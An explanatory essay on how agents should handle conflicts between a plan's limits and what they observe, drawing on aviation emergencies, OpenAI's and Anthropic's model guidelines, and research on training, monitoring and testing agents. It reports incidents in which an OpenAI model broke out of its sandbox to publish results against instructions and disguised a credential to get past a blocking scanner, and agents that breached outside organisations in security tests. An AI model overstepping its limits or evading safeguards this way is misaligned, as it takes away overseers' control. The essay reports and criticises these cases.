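A plan's wording often doesn't make clear which parts are limits. "Use the footbridge" is a limit if the council doesn't allow robots on any other bridge. An agent can mistake a limit for a step, or it can treat a step as a limit, as the one that refused to buy corn from the shop did. If the agent can't tell from the text and a mistake would be serious, it should ask.

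### A limit that looks mistaken

Suppose the operator banned its robots from Mill Lane in spring because of roadworks. In autumn, a robot passes the end of the lane and sees that the workers have gone. It has good evidence that the roadworks are over, but there may now be other reasons for the ban that it doesn't know about, such as complaints from residents. The robot should take another street and report that the ban may be out of date. The detour takes a few extra minutes, and the operator can then lift the ban for the whole fleet if it is no longer needed.

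Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, a model could treat an instruction as inapplicable if it suspected a mistake, for example because the user had left out a "not". But it was supposed to lean towards asking before it did anything with serious consequences. OpenAI allowed no exceptions to the limits on an agent's independent work, even when crossing one seemed to be in the user's interest.

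A limit can also look too loose. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example from the current version, which OpenAI published on 29 October 2026. A user has authorised the model to pay a supplier's recurring invoices of under $5,000 without asking. The model must still stop if there is a problem with the bank details, even when the amount is within the limit. Doubts about a limit are therefore a reason to do less and ask, whether the limit seems too strict or too loose.

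### An emergency with no time to ask

Suppose a cyclist comes round a blind corner towards the robot on a narrow path, and the only free space is the edge of the private yard. The robot has about a second to react. Nearly everyone, probably including the yard's owner, would want it to move half a metre onto the grass, but a rule without exceptions would keep it on the path.

The operator can foresee emergencies like this one and write an exception in advance. The exception would let the robot enter private land to avoid hitting a person, but only as far as necessary, and would require it to then leave and report what it did. The robot would only need to judge whether the exception applies, rather than weigh every limit against the likely outcome.

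An aircraft in flight can't stop, and its crew may have no time to get approval, so aviation regulators had to decide in advance who may break the rules and when. Software agents need such exceptions less often because they can usually stop without doing harm. In the 2025 *Model Spec*, OpenAI made inaction the default when two of its highest-level principles conflicted.

### The captain's emergency authority

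US federal rules make the *pilot in command*, usually the captain, the final authority on operating an aircraft. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the captain may deviate from the general flight rules as far as the emergency requires. The regulator can ask for a written report afterwards. On scheduled airlines, the captain may also deviate from the company's prescribed procedures and minimum weather requirements in such an emergency, but must keep air traffic control and the airline's dispatchers informed and must report any deviation.

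This authority is much narrower than general discretion. A captain can't ignore a rule just because it seems pointless. If the problem can wait, the captain has time to ask for permission. Even in an emergency, the captain may depart from the rules only as far as the situation demands, and a licensed, identifiable person answers for the decision.

Regulators have also decided in advance how to resolve some conflicts. For example, if the aircraft's collision-avoidance system issues a climb command, the pilot may climb without waiting for air traffic control to agree.

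### Three flights and their checklists

On the night of 24 August 2001, an Air Transat Airbus A330 was flying from Toronto to Lisbon with 306 people aboard when a fuel line in its right engine broke. The crew noticed unusual oil readings from that engine. Nearly an hour after the leak began, the aircraft's computer alerted them that the two wings held unequal amounts of fuel.

The checklist for a fuel imbalance had the crew open a valve so that the fuller wing could supply both engines. A caution in the checklist warned crews not to use it if they suspected a leak, and referred them to a separate leak checklist. The Air Transat crew carried out the imbalance procedure from memory and did not read the caution. Fuel from the left wing then flowed to the broken line in the right engine. When the gauges showed far less fuel than planned, the pilots suspected a computer error. Both engines eventually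 stopped. The crew glided for about 19 minutes to an airfield in the Azores, and everyone survived.

Portugal's accident investigators concluded in 2004 that the crew had not recognised the leak, and that their failure to use the leak checklist was the key factor in running out of fuel. Because the crew worked from memory, they also lost the protection of the written procedure's caution about when not to apply it. Such a caution helps only a crew that reads it and takes the possibility of a leak seriously.

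A Qantas crew faced a similar choice on 4 November 2010. An engine on their Airbus A380 burst about four minutes after take-off from Singapore, and fragments cut through the left wing. The aircraft's computer produced so many fault messages that the crew spent about 50 minutes working through the checklists for them. Several messages concerned fuel imbalances, which crews normally correct by transferring fuel between tanks. But the second officer had gone into the cabin and seen fuel leaking from the wing. The crew decided not to transfer any more fuel because they did not know whether the fuel system was intact.

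They also landed about 50 tonnes above the aircraft's maximum landing weight because the damage prevented them from dumping fuel. They did so only after calculating that the aircraft could stop on the runway with about 100 metres to spare.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau traced the accident to a badly made oil pipe in the engine. Its chief commissioner credited the crew's focused and effective action for the safe return. The crew followed most of the computer's procedures and questioned those that assumed an undamaged fuel system. They had advantages that the Air Transat crew lacked, including daylight, five pilots on the flight deck and an obvious sign of damage.

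On 15 January 2009, US Airways flight 1549 flew into a flock of geese at about 2,800 feet, shortly after leaving New York's LaGuardia Airport with 155 people aboard. Both of the Airbus A320's engines lost almost all their thrust, and the crew had only about three and a half minutes before the aircraft came down in the Hudson River.

Airbus had designed its three-page checklist for the loss of both engines above 20,000 feet, where a crew has time to try restarting them. The first officer got through about a third of it. The captain immediately started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, although the crew never reached that item on the checklist.

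The National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2010 that starting the auxiliary power unit early improved the outcome because it maintained electrical power for the flight-control protections. The Board also judged that landing on the river gave the best chance of survival. In simulations, some pilots who turned back at once reached LaGuardia, but an attempt with a realistic 35-second delay for assessing the situation failed. The Board recommended that manufacturers develop checklists for losing both engines at low altitude.

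All three crews got everyone down alive, so these flights are poor evidence of how often improvising works. They do show that following a checklist includes verifying that its assumptions hold. When the crews had to decide, the most useful information often came from outside the checklist, from looking at the wing or checking the altitude.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic require

Developers of language models have to write similar rules for agents that have no licence or regulator. OpenAI's 2025 *Model Spec* required the model to work within an agreed *scope of autonomy*, which defined the subgoals it could pursue, the side effects it could cause, such as spending money, and when it had to pause for approval. The scope also had to include a time after which the model would stop unless someone confirmed a new scope. If the model couldn't complete the task within the scope, it had to notify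 the user and ask for a wider one. Any agents it delegated work to had to keep to the same limits.

OpenAI also warned against very narrow scopes. A user who has to approve every trivial action may start approving everything out of habit.

According to Clubic, the 2026 version still forbids the model from crossing agreed limits, even to benefit the user. In one example, the model has 24 hours to book a business trip to London for no more than $4,000. In another, a user tells the model to get a $150 airline change fee cancelled by any means, and customer service says only bereaved travellers qualify for an exception. The model may not invent a death in the family. It must admit that it failed and ask whether the user is willing to pay.

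*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new versions of the spec. OpenAI added a note instructing the model not to get round restrictions through delegation or indirect action, and a section requiring it to support human attempts to oversee, correct or shut it down. But OpenAI also moved its principle on controlling side effects from the root level, which nobody can override, to the user level, which a user can override explicitly. Mowshowitz regrets this change, though he reports a language model's assessment that it makes no practical difference because users could already authorise side effects. *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (Infobae, 2026) describes the revised principle as clearer about authorisation and trade-offs between goals.

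Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* is the corresponding document for the Claude models. Anthropic explains its reasons at length there because, according to the accompanying post, *Claude's new constitution*, it expects a thorough explanation to make training more likely to cultivate good values.

The version that Anthropic published in January 2026 covers obstacles that Claude may encounter on a long task, such as a failed test, a refused permission or a confirmation step that causes delay. Anthropic asks Claude to guard against reasoning its way to whatever conclusion would let it finish, and to be especially careful before deciding that a safeguard doesn't apply. Reporting that it can't do the task as specified is much better than bypassing a safeguard.

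Anthropic also acknowledges that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time, so Claude should look for ways to ask its question while continuing with other work, or make choices that people can easily see and reverse. Pausing is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action.

The two companies differ more in their reasoning than in what they allow an agent to do. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. The difference is clearest when a model objects to a task. In 2025, OpenAI wanted a model to refuse only when its *chain of command*, the ranking of instructions by authority, required it. Anthropic lets Claude decline on ethical grounds, even when the request comes from Anthropic. *Being Broadly Safe*, a chapter of Anthropic's constitution, explains that supporting human oversight means not actively undermining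 people with the proper authority, for example when they tell the model to stop, and does not require blind obedience.

A model can be free to decline tasks and still have strict limits on its actions, because declining crosses none of them. The companies also reach similar positions on reporting wrongdoing to outsiders. OpenAI's 2025 text prohibited models from reporting it on their own initiative. Anthropic accepts that such reporting could be justified in principle, but asks Claude to rule it out for now because the company doesn't yet trust Claude's judgement enough.

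Anthropic has one rule that resembles emergency authority. When someone's life is at risk, Claude should by default refer users to emergency services or give basic safety information, whatever the business deploying it has instructed. The rule does not authorise any action beyond providing information.

Models may not always behave as the two documents describe. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI has acknowledged its current models don't fully reflect the new text, and Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs may not always match the constitution.

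### Agents that exceeded their scope in 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes several failures of a model the company trained to work alone for long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they hit a restriction. This one often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways out of its *sandbox*, the isolated environment meant to contain it.

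In one internal test, the model found a faster way to train a small language model for a public competition. It had been told to post the results only to Slack, an internal messaging service, but the competition's instructions asked entrants to submit them publicly on GitHub. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then submitted its results to GitHub, following a step in the competition's procedure but breaking a limit set by the people in charge of it.

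In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected a login credential. The model then disguised the credential and wrote in its reasoning that it was doing so to get past the scanner.

OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs. Forgetting might explain the first case, but it can't explain the second, because the model described the restriction while working around it. An agent that is better at noticing conflicts would still need a reason to stop at a limit.

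OpenAI paused internal use of the model and restored limited access after adding new tests, further training and monitoring. It then replayed some of the earlier situations, and the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one of these, the model had many stuck processes and issued a command to end every process it could. The command timed out before it took effect. The system would have permitted it, but a person would be unlikely to have approved such a broad command just to clear stuck searches.

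A more serious case became public the same month, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI paused some training of its most advanced models for two weeks to strengthen its isolation, monitoring and alignment training. Anthropic disclosed a similar problem, Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026, in which its models breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests.

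Reports on later models don't show steady improvement. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, that model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The two findings may come from different tests, so they don't show that the newer model was worse. Most of these accounts come from the developers, who chose which incidents to describe and did not publish how often such behaviour occurs.

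### Strict adherence and discretion

People who favour strict adherence value predictability. If an agent keeps to its limits, others can arrange their work around it, and approving its plan in advance constrains what it does. If it causes harm within those limits, accountability is also clearer because a person set them.

An agent's own errors are another reason for it to ask before crossing a limit. Suppose a robot runs 10,000 errands, and the operator would approve of crossing a limit in 10 of them. The robot recognises 9 of those, but it also wrongly believes that crossing is justified in 1% of the remaining errands, or about 100. If it acts without asking, it crosses a limit about 109 times, and the operator would approve of only 9. If it asks each time, the operator answers about one question per 92 errands and can prevent the other 100 crossings.

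However, strict adherence makes only the agent's actions predictable, and the result may still be bad, as it was for the language-model agents that carried on into roadworks. Asking also depends on someone answering in time, and nobody could have done that for the captain over the Hudson.

The case for discretion starts from Suchman's observation that no plan covers all the circumstances in which someone will carry it out. OpenAI accepts much of this in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which says models should use good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. An agent that asked about every gap in its instructions would be of little use.

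However, entering the yard would break an explicit limit and overrule the person who set it, whereas choosing another street only fills a gap in the instructions. The 2026 *Model Spec*, as Mowshowitz quotes it, warns that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" puts its own judgement in place of theirs. An agent that thinks a limit is wrong can still explain why and leave the decision to the person who set it.

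That reply is weakest when the person can't respond and following the limit would cause serious harm. Emergency exceptions cover only the cases somebody foresaw. In other cases, a designer has to accept occasional harm either from agents that stop or from agents that wrongly believe they are in an emergency. The 2026 incidents are a reason to prefer stopping for current agents, at least where stopping is safe. It may not be safe for a vehicle in traffic or a robot holding something heavy, so these need a different default.

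### Questions to ask before departing from a plan

An agent that has found a conflict can work through four questions, or its designers can build them into its software.

1. *Can it undo the action and its effects?* OpenAI quickly closed its model's submission on GitHub, but other competitors had already seen the method, and at least six later record entries cited it. If the agent can reverse everything that matters, it can rely on weaker evidence. Otherwise, it should look again before acting.
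2. *Does it have the authority?* Replacing a step within the agreed scope needs no new permission. Crossing a limit does, even if the agent could easily undo it and has the technical access to do it.
3. *How long can it wait?* The time available for an answer is the time until waiting causes harm, minus the time the action itself takes. The agent should send its question early and meanwhile keep both options open.
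4. *Whom can it ask?* The person must have authority over the limit in question. The customer can agree to a later delivery but can't give permission to enter a neighbour's yard. A web page or another agent can't grant permission unless someone with authority has delegated it. Some operators arrange for help in advance, as robotaxi companies do with remote staff.

If the agent lacks authority and gets no answer in time, it should cross the limit only under an emergency exception that someone has already approved. Otherwise, it should take the safest option it has permission for and report what happened.

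Suppose the delivery robot is on a riverside path that will flood in 20 minutes, and a fallen tree blocks the way back. The only other exit is through a private yard and takes 5 minutes, so the robot has 15 minutes to get permission. It waits by the yard gate and messages the dispatcher, who normally replies within 4 minutes and can telephone the owner. If no answer comes and the robot's emergency exception lets it enter without permission only when people are in danger, it stays on the path and the operator may lose it. An operator unwilling to accept that risk can agree on a wider exception with the owner before the next flood.

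## Training and testing an agent for plan conflicts

An agent must notice that its plan and its observations disagree before it can ask for permission or weigh a detour. Ordinary training seldom teaches agents to notice this, because the two agree in nearly every example. Developers can change the examples, the plans, the situations that demonstrations start from, or the reward. They can also add a separate program that checks each step while the agent runs. To tell whether these methods work, they need a test that distinguishes an agent that judges plans well from one that just abandons them more often.

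### Examples in which the usual motion fails

Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, studied what robot policies do when a familiar motion no longer suits the task. In 69% of 381 runs of π0.5 on altered LIBERO tasks, the arm carried out a motion from its training, either for the original task, another task or a mixture of the two. It moved incoherently in only 4%. The arm still used camera input to adjust the familiar motion. When the researchers moved the target by 10 cm, the arm followed it. When they also swapped two objects, the arm tracked whichever object was now in the usual place, even though the instruction named the other one.

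More demonstrations of the same kind didn't help. With all the original data instead of a quarter of it, the policy's success rate was still at least 34 percentage points lower on the altered tasks than on ordinary ones. The policy needed examples in which the same instruction calls for different movements in different scenes. Chen and colleagues made these by mirroring or shifting a simulated scene, transforming the arm's path to match, and keeping only the replays that completed the task. They also trained on each original demonstration and its counterpart in the same update.

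Average success rose from 36% to 59% when objects were swapped, but only from 21% to 28% when the instruction changed. On a real robot arm, Chen and colleagues compared a policy trained on 400 demonstrations in one layout with a policy trained on 400 spread over four layouts. When the objects stood in new positions, the one-layout policy succeeded in 3 of 40 trials and the four-layout policy in 30, or 35 with paired training. Success in familiar positions fell slightly, from 40 of 40 trials to 37.

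A counterpart helps only if the image shows which movement is right. In an early version, the researchers mirrored some scenes from front to back, which left the main landmarks in much the same part of the picture. Success on ordinary tasks fell from 94% to 24%. Training the delivery robot on closed bridges whose barriers are out of view would cause the same problem, because the robot would see nearly identical images when it should cross and when it should turn back.

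The policy also improved only on the kind of variation in the new examples, which changed where the bowl should go but never which object to pick up. When an instruction named a new destination, the trained policy wrongly used the old one in 3 of 30 trials, down from 29. When an instruction named a different object, the policy still picked up the bowl.

*CounterAlign* (Kondoh, Ota and colleagues, 2026) keeps the scene and an expert's recorded actions but swaps in the instruction for another task, then trains a reward model to recognise the mismatch. The robot's policy is trained further on the recordings using this reward, so the method needs no new robot runs. Strengthening the link between instruction and action should reduce unwarranted departures from the instruction, but it does not train the robot to stop when the instruction itself is mistaken.

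Both methods have that limit. The instruction is correct in every example, and the robot learns to abandon a memorised motion. To learn to doubt a written plan, it would need examples in which the plan is wrong.

### Plans of varied quality

Developers could train an agent on a mixture of sound plans, plans with a missing step and outdated plans, each with a record of someone handling it well. The closest tested case is the road-mapping network that trained with missing and wrong maps. This training appears to be untested for language-model agents that follow written plans.

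In their study of coding agents, Liu and colleagues call for training models to follow the plans they receive, rather than training one workflow into them. However, an agent trained only on good plans would have no reason to check them, and one trained only on bad plans might start to doubt correct ones, as agents did after MIRAGE's warnings.

The mixture also affects how much evidence the agent requires before it leaves its plan. The barrier report meant a 28% chance of closure when 2% of bridges were closed, but it would mean a 95% chance if half of them were. If half the plans in training were flawed, the agent may therefore leave its route too readily in a city where nearly all routes are good. Developers would need to correct for this, for example by adjusting the agent's threshold for leaving the route once training ends.

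### Corrections from off-plan states

Most demonstrations show an expert succeeding, so a policy rarely learns what to do after something goes wrong. An established remedy in imitation learning is to let the policy act and have an expert demonstrate the right action from wherever the policy ends up. For example, the delivery robot's trainers might leave it at the boathouse gate and steer it back to its route.

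*Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners* (Kumar and Cohen, 2026) applies a related idea to language models, but puts the corrections in the prompt instead of training on them. The method finds the first step of a plan that breaks a rule, such as walking through a wall, and adds a short example of the right move in that situation. On an 8-by-8 grid, 60 training examples were enough to make 89% of plans valid, compared with 59% for the best alternative. Corrections that were sometimes wrong still helped, though less. The rules were already in the model's instructions, so the experiment supports correcting the first bad step but doesn't test whether the model can respond to a surprising observation.

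### Rewarding useful questions

An agent rewarded only for finishing a task earns the same reward whether it asks for missing information or guesses it correctly, so the reward doesn't teach it the difference. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, measured how well agents decide when to ask. They put three to five gaps or contradictions into each of 300 software and database tasks. One request, for example, was for figures on northern California schools but named southern ones. A language model playing a colleague supplied the missing fact if a question targeted it, and replied to any other question that it was irrelevant.

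Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest completion rates of the four models when it had to ask for missing information. Within three attempts, it completed 91% of the database tasks with full information but only 39% when it had to ask. On the software tasks, the figures were 69% and 9%. Asking everything at the start would not have been enough. When Claude had only the description of a database task, its questions covered 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could also explore the database.

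Trinh and colleagues score questions by *precision*, the share that targeted a real gap, and *recall*, the share of gaps that the agent resolved. Their combined score, Ask-F1, is

2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

If an agent asks 50 questions, four of them relevant, and resolves four of five gaps, its recall is 80% but its precision is 8%, so its combined score is only 14.5%. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward based on this score. The model asked better questions and completed more tasks, and the improvement carried over between the two kinds of task. Their simulated colleague always knew the answer and replied at once, but a real dispatcher may not.

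*CIGAsk*, a method in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), rewards each question for the information in the reply. The reward is

log P(correct answer, given the reply) − log P(correct answer, without the reply),

where a fixed reference model supplies the probabilities. If a reply raises the probability from 20% to 80%, the question earns log 4, or about 1.39. A reply that changes nothing earns zero. An agent that never asks gets no signal from this reward, so it can't learn from it to start asking. The method also includes a second reward that depends on whether the agent asked for clarification and whether the request was ambiguous.

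### Asking a mentor in unfamiliar situations

Both of these methods train the agent on tasks that contain gaps. The agent in Trinh and Nguyen's 2024 CoinRun experiment had no such training. The coin was always at the far right during training but could be anywhere in the test. The agent could ask for one action at a time from a mentor, a second agent trained with the coin in varied places, but it usually asked too late.

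The researchers tried five measures of how unsure the agent was about its next action, and had it ask for help when the measure being tested crossed a threshold. Most requests came at the right-hand wall, where the coin had been in training. Asking at random moments worked better than using any of the five measures, and about as well as using a program that looked for unusual images. Random requests probably helped because some of them came early in the level.

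To see how much better the agent could time its requests, the researchers trained the decision to ask on the test levels themselves, which a real developer usually couldn't do. A version that used the screen image asked at 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. A version that used the agent's internal state asked less often when the coin was present (6.1% of steps against 13.4%), and it asked mainly near ledges. The researchers therefore suspected that the internal state contained no information about the coin.

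*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to 23 methods and 19 simulated environments, including grid worlds, video games and robot-arm tasks. The agent could hand control to an expert and later take it back. No method was best in more than three environments, and asking at random, at a preset frequency, again did surprisingly well.

The agent in this study had no access to the expert before the test, so the researchers had to choose its thresholds without one. They used a poorly trained copy in place of the agent and the fully trained agent in place of the expert, then picked the settings that worked best for this pair. Methods tuned this way performed best in 14 of the 19 environments. But in 10 environments, training the decision to ask under test conditions gave much better results, so existing methods could still improve a lot. The experts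 were all programs, and help from people may be slower or less consistent.

### HELM's checks before and after an action

A developer can also leave the policy unchanged and add an *execution monitor*, a program that compares the expected result of a step with the observed one. PLANEX did this with conditions from the plan. Newer monitors learn to recognize success or failure from recorded runs.

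In *HELM*, Zeng, Ding and colleagues (2026) built such a system around OpenVLA. A memory stores images from earlier in the task and records which parts of the task are complete. At each step, the policy proposes an action using the current image and the most similar stored ones. A small network, the *state verifier*, then estimates the chance that the action will lead to failure within five steps. If the estimate is 0.65 or less, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, a controller starts a recovery. After the action, a second network checks whether the current part of the task is complete, and a recovery can also start if it is not. Only this second check compares a result with an expectation, because the verifier makes its prediction before the robot acts.

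If the network is well fitted, the robot's threshold of 0.65 corresponds to a real failure chance of about 32%. In training, each example of failure counted four times as much as an example of success, which multiplies the odds in such a network's output by four. By the detour formula, the threshold would be sensible if going ahead with a doomed action were about twice as bad as a needless recovery.

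The controller recovers from failures through *rollback*. It finds the latest saved image from before the failure, has the policy return to the state shown, and retries that part of the task up to three times. In one run, a pen shifted before the robot grasped it. The verifier's output was 0.81, the robot returned to an earlier position, and the second grasp succeeded.

Zeng and colleagues also tested how well the robot recovered from unannounced disturbances. Partway through a task, they either moved an object by up to 5 cm in each direction or switched the gripper between open and closed, with equal probability. The table shows how often the robot completed the whole task.

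| System | Ordinary long tasks (%) | After a silent disturbance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA alone | 58.4 | 12.3 |
| OpenVLA with further training on the verifier's data | 69.3 | 18.2 |
| HELM without rollback | 75.2 | 23.1 |
| HELM, continuing from the disturbed state | 76.3 | 38.7 |
| HELM without the verifier | 73.1 | 41.7 |
| HELM | 81.5 | 54.2 |

Rollback made the largest difference after a disturbance. It requires that the robot can return to an earlier state, which is impossible after it has spilled a drink. It also retries the same part of the task, which helps if a pen has moved but not if the plan names the wrong drawer. In that case, HELM would use up its attempts and mark the task as failed.

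All the results come from simulation. The chosen threshold worked best on the benchmark used for the main results, so the scores may be slightly too high. Zeng and colleagues did not release their code with the paper, which makes the results harder to check.

### Detecting a task that falls behind schedule

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P^2*, developed a simpler monitor for π0.5. They trained a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the policy's internal activity, to estimate how much of a task remained, using only successful demonstrations. The monitor compares this estimate with the normal schedule:

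score = estimated share remaining − (1 − t/μ),

where t is the current step and μ is the average length of a successful run. Suppose a task normally takes 200 steps. At step 100, half of it should remain. If the probe's estimate is 80%, the score is 0.3, and the monitor raises an alarm if that exceeds its threshold. Finishing early never causes an alarm.

They report an AUROC of 0.788 on six simulated tasks and 0.78 on six real ones. AUROC is the chance that a failed case gets a higher score than a successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A detector also trained on failures reached 0.93 in one of the simulated comparisons, so the probe's main advantages are that it requires no examples of failure and almost no extra computing.

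The schedule can't show why a run is late, because a robot may fall behind either while waiting for a pedestrian or while searching for a missing bottle. A probe can detect only what the policy represents internally, so one might not have worked on the CoinRun agent.

Detectors don't always transfer to new tasks or policies. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that one detector's score fell from 0.90 to 0.63 on tasks it wasn't trained on. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a thesis, reports that a monitor called Sentinel detected over 97% of unknown failures in *diffusion policies*, which produce movements by gradually refining random noise. Sentinel combines a vision-language model with a check that successive predictions agree. On π0.5, the agreement check alone scored 0.48, about the same as chance.

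### A test with four cells

A test of these remedies should vary the plan and the observation separately. For the delivery robot, this gives four cells:

| | Observation right | Observation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plan right (the bridge is open) | The camera shows a clear bridge. The robot should cross. | A shadow looks like a barrier. The robot should look again, then cross. |
| Plan wrong (the bridge is closed) | The camera shows the barrier. The robot should take a detour. | Glare hides the barrier. The robot should find the closure in the city's list, then take a detour. |

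When glare hides the barrier, nothing in the image contradicts the plan. This case tests whether the robot checks important assumptions even when it sees no sign of a problem. The test is fair only if the robot has some other way to learn about the closure.

Tests need cases where the plan is right because agents abandon good plans too. Oota and colleagues found that agents often strayed from plans they had written themselves, so an agent that abandons a wrong plan may not have noticed that it was wrong. These cases also show whether a remedy does harm. When six models in the *Agent Planning Benchmark* by Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) criticised and revised their own choice of next step, five became less accurate, by 7 to 11 percentage points.

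Within each cell, testers should score four things separately:

- *Noticing* means that the agent registers the mismatch. Testers can look for a pause, a second look or a question, since a written explanation may leave out what influenced the agent.
- *Attribution* means that it finds the right cause. The agent that walked past its turn in the snow noticed a mismatch but failed here.
- *Response* means that it chooses a suitable action within its authority, such as looking again, repairing the plan or asking.
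- *Recovery* means that it then reaches the goal, or stops safely if it can't.

Suppose an agent notices 80% of conflicts, attributes half of those correctly, responds well to 90% of the correctly attributed ones and recovers in 75% of those cases. It would then handle 27% of conflicts correctly at every step. Perfect noticing would raise this to 34%, while perfect attribution would raise it to 54%. Developers could not work out from the overall success rate alone which step to improve.

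Sun and colleagues scored responses in this way for 300 cases in which a tool returned an error and a substitute was available. Gemini 3 Pro switched to the substitute in 78% of cases. GPT-4o did so in 42% and took a different action in 46%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash tried the broken tool again in 24%.

Testers should also run the same tasks without a plan. If an agent fails just as often with no plan as with a wrong one, it may lack the skill to do the task, and over-adherence is not the main problem. This baseline also shows whether plans help. Sun and colleagues found that, on 200 tool-use tasks, writing a plan first raised GPT-4o's score from 76.3 to 79.2 but lowered Qwen3-VL-235B's from 80.7 to 79.1.

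### Comparing two agents at realistic rates

Suppose agent A abandons 60% of wrong plans and 5% of right ones, while agent B abandons 85% of wrong plans and 30% of right ones. If a test contains only wrong plans, B looks much better. If half the plans are wrong, the agents tie, because each makes the right choice 77.5% of the time.

Suppose that 20 plans in 1,000 are wrong, as with the closed bridges. A follows 8 of the wrong plans and abandons 49 correct ones, while B follows 3 wrong plans and abandons 294 correct ones. A therefore makes the right choice 94.3% of the time, compared with 70.3% for B.

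Which agent is better still depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The table counts a needless departure from the plan as 1 unit of harm and includes an agent that never leaves its plan.

| Cost of following a wrong plan | A's total | B's total | Never leaving the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 129 | 324 | 200 |
| 49 | 441 | 441 | 980 |
| 100 | 849 | 594 | 2,000 |

B follows five fewer wrong plans than A but makes 245 more needless departures. It is therefore the better agent only if following a wrong plan is more than 245 ÷ 5 = 49 times as bad as a needless departure. If it is only 10 times as bad, B does worse than an agent that ignores every conflict. If 20% of plans were wrong, B would be better than A whenever following a wrong plan was more than 4 times as bad as a needless departure.

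A developer who doesn't know what penalties to use can report results for a range of them. Danesh and colleagues did this for requests for help. They subtracted a penalty for each step under the expert's control, repeated the test with different penalties, and combined the results into one score.

### Signs of a misleading test

A test with only wrong plans rewards agents like B, and even an agent that abandons every plan would get full marks for departing from them. A less obvious problem arises when the wrong plans look different from the right ones. If a language model rewrote only the wrong plans, an agent could learn to distrust the model's style. Testers can check for this by training a simple classifier on the plans alone. If the classifier can pick out the wrong plans, an agent might be able to do the same without using its observations. Rewriting the right plans in the same way should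 remove the cue.

Impossible tasks can also give misleading results, because a robot that reaches for a missing bottle, as in LIBERO-PRO, may never have learned to stop. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) avoids this problem by giving the robot a different instruction that it can carry out in the same familiar scene. Impossible tasks are useful if refusing counts as the right answer and the test also includes similar possible tasks. Sun and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 72% of tasks with contradictory requirements but only 16% of those that lacked a necessary tool.

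Finally, an agent can succeed by luck. It may guess a missing fact correctly, or leave a wrong route for no reason and still reach its goal. Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if models passed it at most 5% of the time without asking for the missing facts, and at least one model passed it nearly 90% of the time when given all the facts. For plan conflicts, testers can compare the agent with one that leaves its plan equally often but at random. If the random agent recovers from just as many wrong plans, the real agent's successes are no evidence that it noticed the plans were wrong.

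## People who supervise an agent following a plan

Even an agent that does well in such tests will sometimes follow a wrong plan or abandon a right one, so operators usually put a person in charge. A dispatcher might watch 20 delivery robots on a screen, approve their requests to leave a route and step in when one gets stuck. This helps only if the dispatcher notices errors that the robots miss. Since the early 1990s, psychologists have studied how well people notice a system's errors, mostly in flight simulators, and have found that people often miss them when the system is usually right.

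*Automation complacency* is when the person responsible for an automated system monitors it too little and so misses its failures. *Automation bias* is accepting an automated system's advice instead of checking other available evidence. A dispatcher is complacent if a robot stops at a shadow without sending an alert and the dispatcher doesn't look at its camera for ten minutes. The dispatcher shows automation bias if the robot reports a closed bridge and the dispatcher approves a detour without opening the attached picture, which shows the bridge open. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues separate the two similarly, treating missing advice as a test of complacency and wrong advice as a trigger for automation bias.

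Researchers mostly studied complacency and automation bias separately until Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They argued that both depend on how people divide their attention. Complacency appears when someone has to do manual tasks while monitoring an automated one. People tend to attend to the manual tasks, understandably, since those stop when the person does. In automation bias, the person gives too little attention to evidence that could contradict the automation's advice. Parasuraman and Manzey found both problems in experts as well as beginners.

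### Monitoring a system that is usually right

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported the founding experiment on complacency in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every 10 minutes.

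After about 20 minutes, people monitoring a routine with constant reliability detected far fewer of its failures than people monitoring one whose reliability changed. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently in both cases. They could evidently see and understand the display, so the competing tasks more likely caused the missed failures.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that she also published in 1999 with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights, keeping a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

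| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
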